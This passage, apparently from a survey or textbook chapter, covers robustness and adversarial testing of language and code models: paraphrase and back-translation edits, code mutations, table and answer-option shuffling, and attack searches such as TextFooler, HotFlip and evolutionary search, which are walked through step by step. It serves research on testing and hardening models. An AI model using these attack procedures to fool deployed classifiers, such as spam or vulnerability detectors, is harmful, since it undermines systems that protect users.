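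Back-translation rewrites the whole sentence by translating it into another language and back. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, went through Portuguese and French. Their translation models also supplied a score for each paraphrase. Let P(x′|x) be the probability that the round trip turns x into x′. This number alone is misleading, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the probability among them. They therefore divided it by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

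S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

Paraphrases were kept if they scored at least 0.0008, a threshold derived from human judgments, so a paraphrase could be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original wording. Back-translation mostly makes small changes. On film reviews, its successful edits differed from the original by 9 characters on average, compared with 43 for successful edits written by people.

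Rewriting a whole sentence may change its tone even if it keeps the facts. For example, changing "never boring" to "not especially boring" makes a review less positive. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2022) reports that a classifier found much the same mix of positive and negative in Spanish tweets after they were translated into English. Automatic paraphrasing, however, greatly reduced the hate speech that a classifier detected in English tweets, for instance by dropping the word "savage" from an insult. The paper compares only overall proportions, so changes to individual tweets could have cancelled out in the translation test.

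Adding an irrelevant sentence tests whether the model can ignore a distraction. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, Robin Jia and Percy Liang did this for reading comprehension in 2017, using hand-written rules to produce a sentence for each item. The sentence must be irrelevant to the label, and it is not always obvious whether it is. "The cinema was freezing" doesn't change the verdict on the film, but it may change the correct output if the task is to judge the mood of the whole text. In question answering, the added sentence must not supply another correct answer.

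Layout edits change spaces, line breaks, punctuation, or the headings and instructions around the text. They test whether the model depends on incidental features of its prompt. When Ribeiro and colleagues doubled the question mark at the end of each question, a reading-comprehension model got 3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Layout edits keep every word of a review, so they rarely change its sentiment, but they can change which output counts as correct. If the new format uses "1" instead of "positive", the grader has to accept the two as equivalent. Changing the line breaks in a poem or a table may also change its meaning.

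### From single edits to reusable rules

A list of single failures is tedious to read and says little about what else the model will get wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore turned successful edits into search-and-replace rules. Suppose that changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" alters a model's answer. Their program proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts the smallest change, What → Which, and proposes versions with some context, such as What color → Which color, or more generally What NOUN → Which NOUN.
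2. It applies each rule to many sentences and discards those that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time by the back-translation score. What → Which fails, because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?".
3. It selects a small set of rules that together change as many correct predictions as possible, adding at each step the rule that contributes most beyond those already chosen.
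4. A person reads the rules and rejects any that change the meaning.

The rule film → movie changed 1% of a sentiment model's correct predictions, movie → film changed 2%, and is → was changed 4%. A rule replaces only the first match, so the rule is → was turns our review into "The film was long, but it is never boring", which mixes tenses but keeps the sentiment.

The researchers also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write rules. The rules they wrote changed 3.3% of the correct sentiment predictions, while the mined rules they accepted changed 10.9%. For a model that answered questions about pictures, the figures were 3.0% and 14.2%. Checking the mined rules also took less time than writing new ones.

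The human check was necessary because the automatic filter passed many rules that the experts rejected. On average, they accepted 17 of 20 mined rules for sentiment but fewer than 9 of 20 for questions about pictures. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". Even an accepted rule holds only for texts like the ones people checked it on. Replacing "film" with "movie" works in cinema reviews but fails in a review of a camera.

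### A library of 117 edits

In *NL-Augmenter* (2021), Dhole, Gangal and colleagues collected 117 edits, which volunteers wrote as short programs. The edits include typing errors, ciphers, synonyms, back-translation, added sentences, extra spaces, and swaps of names and genders. The contributors tagged each edit by whether it preserved meaning, and tried many of them on four BERT and RoBERTa models, which are now old.

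The edits tagged as always preserving meaning lowered accuracy more than those tagged as possibly changing the meaning. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, with each average taken over 17 to 22 edits.

| Task of the model | Meaning always preserved | Meaning possibly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short texts | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Duplicate questions | 7.4 | 5.2 |
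| Natural language inference | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Sentiment of long reviews | 9.9 | 1.5 |

One would expect the possibly meaning-changing edits to lower accuracy more, because the contributors scored the models against the original labels. An edit that changes the correct label should lower even a perfect model's accuracy. The meaning-preserving edits also changed fewer texts on average (61 to 72%, compared with 73 to 87% for the possibly meaning-changing edits), so the number of texts changed does not explain the result.

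Dhole and colleagues warn that people assigned the tags by hand and may have done so inconsistently. The kind of edit probably matters too. Replacing letters with look-alikes leaves a text readable for a person, yet it cut accuracy from 94% to 56% on short sentiment texts and from 91% to 47% on inference. Edits to words lowered the inference model's accuracy by only 4.4 points on average. At least one score appears to be a mistake, because it shows a 94-point drop on short sentiment texts from an edit that changed none of them. The sizes of these drops are weak evidence about current models, but a tester still can't infer from a large drop that an edit changed the meaning, or take a library's "meaning-preserving" tag as proof that it didn't.

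### Letting a language model write the edits

Most testers now ask a language model for paraphrases. A typical instruction, from *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), is "Paraphrase the following text 5 times, preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations." The researchers applied it to 53,966 benchmark questions, too many to rewrite by hand, and the model refused to paraphrase only 31.

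Language models write fluent paraphrases and can restructure a sentence in ways that back-translation seldom does. The tester can also ask for a particular change. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) breaks paraphrasing down into named operations on specific spans of text, so a tester can see which operation was involved when a model fails.

Instructions to the paraphrasing model can protect whatever the label depends on. For mathematics problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Flash to preserve every number, formula, unit and condition. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions and requested another paraphrase if they differed. This check is useful because instructions alone don't always work. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited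 400 paraphrases written under similar instructions and found that 13 had different numbers and 6 broke off in mid-sentence. Some paraphrases also solved part of the problem. In one problem, someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them. The paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3", so the answer was the same but the model under test no longer had to subtract.

A generator that varies the wording more may also change the meaning more often. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) compared generators on factual questions, using DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each paraphrase kept the question's meaning. Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning 99% of the time but often nearly copied the question, with a diversity score of 0.48 out of 1. The smaller and older Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but preserved the meaning only 65% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 preserved it 96% of the time and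 scored 0.88 for diversity, though it was evaluating its own paraphrases.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B to write varied paraphrases that preserve the question and make other models fail. This raised its diversity score to 0.93 and its consistency to 87%. In a smaller sample, human readers found that 83% of single paraphrases preserved the question. The generator's instructions suggest passive voice, nested clauses, double negatives and archaic language. Such paraphrases are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't show how often a model fails on ordinary users' rewordings.

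Machine-written paraphrases also tend to sound alike. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that texts rephrased by a LLaMA model were more predictable than the originals and varied less in sentence length. Asking the same model for more paraphrases may therefore add little variety. Switching to another model may not help much either, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models give similar responses to open-ended prompts.

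The generator may also be related to the model under test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models translating from Aymara and Bemba into English had an advantage on source texts they had written themselves. It attributed the advantage to each model's uniform style, and the advantage shrank when the texts were more varied. If the same holds for paraphrases, a model that receives rewordings in its own style will look more robust than it is. Using a generator from another developer and having people write some of the paraphrases reduces this risk.

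### Editing the most influential word

Most words in a text have little effect on a model's output, so random edits waste effort. In *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*, Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021) found the words that most influenced a model and replaced them with words that had similar vectors. In one example, "good reception" became "fantastic reception". For one of the models they tested, which sorted consumer complaints by financial product, replacing the most influential 10% of words lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%, while replacing a random 10% lowered it to 86%. They did not restrict the replacements in that experiment, so some may have changed a complaint's correct category.

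Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, combined this idea with a language model that writes the edit. Their preferred measure of a word's influence is occlusion, which hides the word and records how far the model's score for its original answer falls:

influence of word t = f(x) − f(x without t).

Here f is that score. If hiding "never" in the review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.20, the word's influence is 0.70. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, then removes or weakens the most influential word, a step the researchers call ablation. In a variant called injection, it adds a distracting word taken from texts that the model under test misclassified.

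The tests covered four small classifiers on film reviews, news and software issue reports. On average, 4.6% of the ablations written by the language model changed the classifier's answer and passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency, compared with 1.5% for deleting a word. When the language model ablated a random word instead of an influential one, the figure was still 3.9%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting and only a little from the choice of word. For injection, choosing the word by its influence made no reliable difference.

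It is doubtful whether ablating the most influential word is a label-preserving edit. If a sentiment model works properly, that word is probably the one that expresses the sentiment. Deleting "never" from the review leaves "it is boring", and a model that switches to "negative" is right. Human judges found that the original label still held after 89.8% of the language model's ablations and 73.7% of plain deletions. A perfect classifier would therefore change its answer after about 10% of the language model's ablations. The classifiers did so after about 7% on average, before the automatic checks, so the raw rate alone is not evidence of a fault.

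The checks remove many bad edits. For one sentiment model, they cut the rate for plain deletions from 17.6% to 1.7%. But they are lenient, because an edit needs to score only 0.08 out of 1 for preserving meaning. One example edit in the paper changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". It scores 0.65 and would pass easily, although it reverses the verdict.

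Ablation works better when the influential word is not needed for the label. One news classifier changed its answer when Chen and Besenk removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks. Another model misclassified bug reports when the word "bug" was removed, even though the text still contained an error message. A reader could still tell the right category in both cases, so the changed answers are real faults. Before counting such a failure, a tester should read the text without the influential word and check that the label is still clear.

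## Building edits to code, tables, graphs and answer lists

A person has to judge whether "a pathetic story" still means "a sad story". Programs, tables, graphs and logic problems require less judgment because they have a formal semantics, a set of fixed rules that determine what they mean. Under those rules, some edits preserve the label by construction. A tester can show this once for an edit and then apply it to any number of inputs, as long as each input meets the edit's conditions, which are easy to overlook.

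### One function and three edits

This Python function averages a list of prices and skips negative ones, which stand for missing data. The `continue` statement jumps to the next price.

```python
def mean_price(prices):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p < 0:
            continue
        total += p
        count += 1
    mean = total / count
    return mean
```

For the list [4, −1, 6] it returns 5.

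The simplest edit is to rename a variable. Changing `total` to `acc` throughout does not change the result, but the new name must not already be in use. Changing `total` to `count` would merge two variables, and the function would return 1 for every list that contains a valid price. Renaming `prices` can break other code that passes the list by that name, as in `mean_price(prices=[4, 6])`.

Another edit adds dead code, which never affects the result. A tester could insert `if count < 0: total = 99` above the line that computes the mean. The count never falls below zero, so the assignment never runs.

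The last edit turns the for loop into a while loop:

```python
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        p = prices[i]
        if p < 0:
            continue
        total += p
        count += 1
        i += 1
```

This version loops forever on the first negative price, because `continue` skips `i += 1`. Moving `i += 1` to just below `p = prices[i]` fixes it.

Compiling the edited program would not have caught the mistake, because the faulty loop is valid Python. A Java compiler also rejects undeclared names and mismatched types, but no compiler checks whether two programs do the same thing.

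Unit tests run both versions on chosen inputs and compare the outputs. The list [4, 6] gives 5 either way, so a test suite with no negative price would miss the fault. The repaired loop is still not fully equivalent to the original. The for loop accepts a set such as {4, 6}, but the while loop crashes because it looks up elements by position, which Python sets don't allow.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, count an edit as semantics-preserving if the edited program still passes its tests. One of their edits, partial loop unrolling, takes the last iteration out of a loop and writes it below the loop. They illustrate it with a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, but the unrolled version they print adds the last number whether or not it is even. For the list 1, 2, 3, the original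 returns 2 and the unrolled version returns 5, while for 1, 2, 3, 4 both return 6. This may be only a misprint, but the unrolled version would pass any set of tests whose lists all ended in an even number.

A formal equivalence checker translates both programs into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for an input on which they differ. If the solver proves there is none, the programs agree on every input. Loops make this difficult, and a common compromise is to check only lists up to a certain length. No checker can settle every pair of programs, because it could then tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For any program P and input w, let program A run P on w and then print 1, and let program B just print 1. A and B are equivalent exactly when P stops on w. Turing's result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular pair of programs or a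 particular kind of edit.

How closely an edited program must match the original depends on the task. Many studies use output prediction, in which the model reads a program and one input and predicts what the program returns. The tester can get the right answer by running the edited program on that input, even if the two versions behave differently on other inputs. Tests of bug repair need a stronger guarantee, because the edit must preserve the bug and all the program's other behavior. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) therefore required the same tests to pass and the same tests to fail after each edit. One of its edits swaps the two strings in a Java comparison, changing `a.equals(b)` to `b.equals(a)`. If `b` is missing (null), the first version returns false but the second crashes, and only a test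 with a missing value would reveal the difference.

### Names as evidence

Equivalent programs can have different labels. Suppose a tester renames the function `mean_price` to `f` and its list to `a`, then asks a model for a one-line summary of the code. A reader can still tell that the code averages the non-negative numbers in a list, but not that the numbers are prices, so the model is right to leave prices out of its summary. The same applies to a model that suggests names for functions.

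Repair is a harder case, because the right fix depends on what the programmer meant the code to do. One of the bugs used by Le-Cong and colleagues is in a function called `greatestCommonDivisor`, which mishandles zeros. Without that name, a repair system would have to work out from faulty code what the function should return.

### What the edits do to code models

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested how well 14 models predict the outputs of the 800 short Python functions in CruxEval. They edited the functions in two ways. The first swaps operands or blocks, converts loops or inserts dead code. The second replaces all the names with ones from 50 popular Python projects, which are familiar but out of place. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for five of the models.

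| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |

The 23-point drop that makes GPT-5.2 look by far the most brittle doesn't measure sensitivity to code edits alone. The model also fell from 99% to 76% when Spiess and colleagues left the code unchanged and only added instructions to consider types and exceptions. The original benchmark may have been in its training data, giving it an advantage that any change removed, or the runs may have differed in some other condition.

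Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine models on CruxEval and on 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and found much larger drops for some edits. These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench programs with a correct prediction:

| Edit | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 62.6 |
| Variable renamed | 98.5 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
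| Comparison mirrored (x == 0 to 0 == x) | 81.0 | 76.0 | 58.5 |
| If and else branches swapped | 78.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| For loop to while loop | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Loop partly unrolled | 29.0 | 29.6 | 18.4 |

Some of these drops may come from how the results were counted. A program without a suitable loop cannot be unrolled, and the paper doesn't report how many programs each edit could be applied to. If programs that couldn't be edited counted as wrong answers, even a perfect model would score low. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored almost the same on unrolled code, both here and on CruxEval (23.0% and 24.4%), as would be expected if this limited the highest possible score. The counting may also explain why eight of the nine models scored higher after renaming. Each program could have two edited versions, so a model may have had two chances to get it right.

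A single example can also mislead. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq` in a function from a programming contest. SemCoder, a model trained to reason about code, predicted the original function's output on its first attempt but failed on the renamed version even after five rounds of feedback. Across the whole benchmark, however, SemCoder's score rose by 14 points after renaming.

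Renaming lowered GPT-5.2's score on CruxEval by 23 points in the study by Spiess and colleagues and raised it by one point in the other study. On the unedited functions, Gemini 3 scored 99% in the first study and 77% in the second. The studies used different prompts, time limits and new names, so the score changes they measured can't be compared directly.

Equivalent rewrites also affect models that only classify code. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) found that four of these models did consistently worse on rewritten programs when sorting them by the problem they solve or recognising programs that do the same job. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, warns that the field relies heavily on a few popular edits, so its tests may miss deeper weaknesses.

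### Edits no programmer would write

Programmers don't give variables names like `eAJMfVcq`, so a model that fails on code with such names may have a real weakness, or it may just be seeing something unlike its training data. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that people also find code harder to follow when the names are poor. Le-Cong and colleagues argue that failures on unnatural code waste developers' effort, since such code rarely occurs in practice, and they set out to measure how much of the reported brittleness comes from such code.

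They first interviewed four senior developers and decided to count an edit as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its coding conventions. They then applied 18 kinds of edit to 220 real bugs in Java programs, which gave 1,098 edited versions, and had five developers rate each one. At least four of the five considered the edit natural in 58% of cases and unnatural in 20%, and the other 22% were disputed. Developers rejected 16% of renamings and 7% of changes to expressions, but nearly two thirds of the rewritten statements. In one of these, swapping the branches of a long if-else chain put most of the chain inside the first branch.

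Seven repair systems then tried to fix the original and edited bugs. The researchers graded each patch as wrong, plausible (it passes the tests but is incorrect) or correct, and recorded a change whenever the grade rose or fell. Unnatural edits caused 24.6% of the changes and natural ones 52.4%. Le-Cong and colleagues call the changes caused by unnatural edits false alarms. This report does not count them as false alarms if the program's behaviour stayed the same, but they may matter less in practice.

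Unnatural edits were also more common among the changes than among the edits as a whole, though not by much. Per edit, they were

(24.6 / 19.5) ÷ (52.4 / 58.4) ≈ 1.4

times as likely as natural edits to change the result. Most of the brittleness would therefore remain if the tester used only natural edits. With those alone, the grade changed for 9% of bugs with the steadiest system, SequenceR, and for 29% with RepairLLaMA. Not all of these changes were for the worse. RepairLLaMA produced a better patch for 13% of bugs after some edit and a worse one for 17%.

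The effect on overall scores varied widely between systems. InCoder made 9.0% fewer correct repairs with all edits but only 1.5% fewer with natural ones, so whether it counts as robust depends on which edits the tester allows. RepairLLaMA made 23.2% fewer with all edits and 23.1% fewer with natural ones.

The human ratings took about 60 hours and cost 800 dollars, and the raters' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Le-Cong and colleagues also tried an automatic measure, which compares how predictable the code is to a language model before and after the edit. Given one natural and one unnatural edit, this measure would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance.

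Whether edits need to look natural depends on who writes the code the model will see. A repair tool for everyday use will mostly see ordinary code, so natural edits test it better. A model that looks for security holes may face people who want to fool it, so odd-looking edits are a fair test too. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) notes that attackers can deliberately rewrite vulnerable code, and reports that most detectors did worse after simple changes to conditions and loops.

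### Tables and records

In a relational table, each row is a separate record and each value is identified by its column name, so the order of the rows and columns carries no information. But a language model receives the table as one sequence of text, usually row by row. If the header stays on top, a table with n data rows and m columns can be arranged in n! × m! ways, or about 1.6 billion for eight rows and eight columns.

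Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, shuffled tables in three question-answering datasets. Gemini 2.5 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored the match from 0 to 1, without seeing the table. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| Dataset | Original | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | Rows and columns shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ (Wikipedia tables) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
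| TATQA (financial reports) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| FeTaQA (free-form answers) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Gemini 2.5 itself fell from 0.88 to 0.68 on WTQ after shuffling, and the best open model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 0.47 to 0.33.

Some questions depend on order, such as "who is listed first?". Dong and colleagues searched for words like "first", "last" and "top", checked the matches by hand and removed 3.0% of the questions in WTQ, 0.6% in FeTaQA and none in TATQA. A keyword search can miss cases, especially in financial tables, where a heading such as "Current assets" often has its own row above the items it covers and shuffling separates them. Reversing the rows keeps neighbours together and hardly affected GPT-4o on TATQA, so part of the larger drop after shuffling may reflect lost information. Row order also matters in a table of monthly sales, unless a column gives the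 month and lets a reader restore the order.

Reordering columns generally did more damage than reordering rows. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves its text intact. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of table tasks, also found that shuffling columns reduced performance more. In *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026), reordering columns also affected the vectors that models compute for whole tables more than reordering rows did.

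JSON, a common data format, puts the column name next to every value, as in {"city": "Oslo", "year": 2024}. This may be why two chat models in *MMTU* handled tables better in JSON than in other formats. The JSON standard defines such a record as an unordered collection, so swapping the "city" and "year" entries preserves its meaning. Lists in square brackets are ordered, so shuffling them may change the data. Dong and colleagues expect models to be sensitive to the order of JSON records too, but they did not test this.

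### Graphs and premises

A graph's structure is the pattern of links between its nodes, and it doesn't depend on the nodes' names or the order in which a prompt lists the links. A question about structure alone, such as whether the graph is connected, has the same answer after any relabelling. If the question names particular nodes, the tester has to relabel those too. For example, the distance from A to D in the chain A–B–C–D is 3. Swapping the names A and C gives C–B–A–D, where the distance from A to D is 1, so the equivalent question asks for the distance from C to D, which is still 3. If the answer is itself a node, the correct output changes with the names, and the tester has to translate the new answer back to the original names before comparing the two.

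The premises of a logic problem are also unordered, because "P and Q" entails whatever "Q and P" entails. "Pip is a swift" and "All swifts are birds" imply that Pip is a bird in either order. But if the second premise begins "It is also", or a later one refers to "the first rule", reordering can change what the text says. A tester should replace such references with names before shuffling.

### Answer options

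Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question leaves the right option unchanged but may change its letter, so the test has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters. Options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" refer to other options, so they have to stay in place or be left out of the test.

Four options can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, so testing every order takes a lot of compute. A cyclic test uses only four orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option appears once in each position, but its neighbours hardly change. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) instead places the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, and so on. If accuracy differs between these runs, the model favours or avoids certain positions.

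Reordering the answer options can lower scores substantially. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) took questions with several correct options and shuffled each question's options once. All three models tested did worse, and the share of questions that Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, got exactly right fell by 24 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about the cause. A model might favour the letter A because it is common in text, or it might favour whatever comes first. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the literature and reports that some studies attribute the bias to the letters, while others find a preference for the most recent option. Moving the correct answer around can't settle this if the letters always run from A to D. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D, but notes that its design could not show whether the letter or the last place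 was responsible. Labelling the same list D, C, B, A would separate the two, because a model that avoids the letter D would then avoid the first option instead of the last.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) measures how often a model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered, and how unevenly it picks the letters in those cases. Low figures on an easy test are weak evidence that a model has no position bias. According to that paper, Tamba (2026) tried every order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range the models made too few mistakes for a bias to be detectable, so testing a strong model requires questions it often gets wrong.

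## Finding the worst edit, training against it and proving that none exists

A tester can try every order of four answer options, but not every version of a film review in which most words have substitutes. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight similar words in place of each word in IMDB film reviews, and the median review had 10³¹ versions. A tester who can't run them all can ask three questions about them:

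- **How often does the model fail on a random edit?** The tester draws edits at random and counts the failures. The result shows how much trouble to expect from ordinary variation in wording, as long as the random edits resemble it.
- **Does any allowed edit make the model fail?** An algorithm searches for one. This matters when someone has a reason to look for failures, as a spammer does, and it gives developers a concrete error to study. If the search finds nothing, a failure may still exist.
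- **Can anyone prove that no allowed edit makes it fail?** Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It covers every allowed edit, including all those that no search has tried.

The answers can differ greatly. Suppose one in 1,000 of a review's 10³¹ versions fools the model. Then 10²⁸ versions cause a failure, but a tester who tries 100 random versions has only about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

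Search can also miss failures. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) used sets of edits small enough to test every edited version of a sentence. In one test, an edit could swap one pair of neighbouring letters and replace one letter with an adjacent one on the keyboard. A sentiment model that reads text letter by letter classified 77.0% of the original sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% when a search chose the edits, but it classified every version correctly for only 23.0% of sentences. The search therefore missed failures in 13.5% of sentences.

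### A greedy search, step by step

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues whose substitutes came up earlier, became the model for many later searches. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only its confidence in each label. For a text that the model classifies correctly, it proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
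2. Take the highest-ranked word and list up to 50 words whose corrected vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if a separate model for comparing sentences scores the similarity below a threshold.
5. Run the model under test on what is left. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

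Suppose a model calls the review "The plot is simple but the acting is superb" positive with a confidence of 0.94 (all scores here are invented). Deleting "superb" lowers the confidence to 0.52, deleting "acting" lowers it to 0.85, and the other words matter less, so the search starts with "superb". It rejects "superbly" as the wrong part of speech and "lavish" because it changes the sentence too much, which leaves three candidates. None changes the model's prediction, so the search keeps one of them, "terrific", and moves on to "acting".

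| Version | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| The plot is simple but the acting is superb | 0.94 |
| The plot is simple but the acting is excellent | 0.92 |
| The plot is simple but the acting is magnificent | 0.83 |
| The plot is simple but the acting is terrific | 0.71 |
| The plot is simple but the performing is terrific | 0.58 |
| The plot is simple but the performance is terrific | 0.46 |

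The last version changes the model's label to "negative", although any reader would call it positive. The search used 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the candidates. The procedure is the same for question answering if the model outputs a probability for the correct answer.

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) shows a search of this kind on a negative review of a dinosaur film. The search changed "boredom" to "ennui", "save" to "preserve" and "unfortunately" to "regrettably", and the model's confidence in "negative" fell from 84% to 77%, then 63%, then 43%. Unlike TextFooler, this method uses the model's internals to choose among synonyms.

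TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6% of the words on average and made 1,134 queries per review. On shorter film reviews, of about 20 words, it reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 17% of the words changed and 166 queries per review.

These figures assume that the substitutes preserve the label, but some do not. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". If the search replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the right answer becomes "neutral", so a model that gives that answer has not failed. The low ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues suggest that a tester can't count search results as failures until people have read them.

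### Gradients and evolution

A tester with full access to the model can save queries by using gradients. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for a news classifier that reads single characters. The classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b at position i changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in the loss L is

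∂L/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a).

One run of the model and one gradient computation give this estimate for every possible swap. Trying each swap separately in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs. The estimate is approximate because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a swap is a large change. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text at a time.

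HotFlip fooled the news classifier on 98% of texts. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about the centenary of Soweto from world news to science and technology. Changing whole words was harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each substitute to have a similar vector to the original word and the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment model on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

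Another weakness of greedy search is that it never reconsiders a choice. In the invented example, it would miss a pairing of "magnificent" with another word for "acting" that does more damage than "terrific" does. Evolutionary search explores such combinations. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, start with 60 versions of a text, each with one random word replaced by its most damaging substitute. They then pair up versions, favouring those that most raise the model's confidence in the wrong label. Each pair produces a new version that takes each word at random from one parent or the other and then receives one more substitution. Within 20 generations, this fooled a sentiment model on 97% of IMDB reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy search using the same substitutions. Like TextFooler, the evolutionary search needs only the model's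 confidence scores.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, because a new search method often comes with a new list of allowed edits. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, ran the methods on identical lists. These are their results for a BERT sentiment model on reviews from Yelp, with substitutes from corrected word vectors:

| Search method | Access needed | Reviews that fooled the model | Queries per review |
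|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | Confidence scores | 29.9% | 61 |
| Words ranked by gradient | Model internals | 33.2% | 55 |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | Confidence scores | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy, comparing all words at every step | Confidence scores | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, keeping eight versions | Confidence scores | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Evolutionary search | Confidence scores | 37.6% | 5,098 |
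| Particle swarm | Confidence scores | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Particle swarm search resembles evolutionary search but also mixes each version with the best ones found so far. It found the most failures but used more than 100 times as many queries as TextFooler's ranking. On these reviews, evolutionary search used more queries than the plain greedy method and found fewer failures. Ranking the words once takes a number of queries proportional to the length of the text, whereas comparing all words again after every swap takes a number proportional to the square of the length. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or small budgets, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

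Jin and colleagues found the ranking essential, while Yoo and colleagues found that random order did nearly as well, but the two studies limited the search differently. Jin and colleagues allowed both searches to change the same share of words, and BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell to 11.5% with ranking but only to 68.3% with random order. Yoo and colleagues let a search continue until it had tried every word. With this list of substitutes, ranking mainly reduced the number of changes needed to find a failure, though with a larger list it also found more failures (92% against 72%).

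The list of allowed edits mattered more than the search method. The same greedy search fooled the model on 39.5% of reviews with substitutes from corrected vectors, 63.2% with substitutes from WordNet and 93.2% with substitutes from HowNet, another dictionary of word meanings. A looser list gives any search more ways to fool the model, including edits that change the review's meaning. A success rate is therefore uninformative unless the list and the budget are also reported.

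### Training on edited text

The obvious remedy is to train the model on edited texts with their original labels. The simplest version, data augmentation, adds randomly edited copies to the training data. Jia and colleagues added four such copies of each IMDB review. A normally trained network got only 7.9% of test reviews right when an evolutionary search chose the substitutions, and augmentation raised this to 35.2%. Using up to 64 copies per review did not bring it close to the network's 89% accuracy on unedited reviews.

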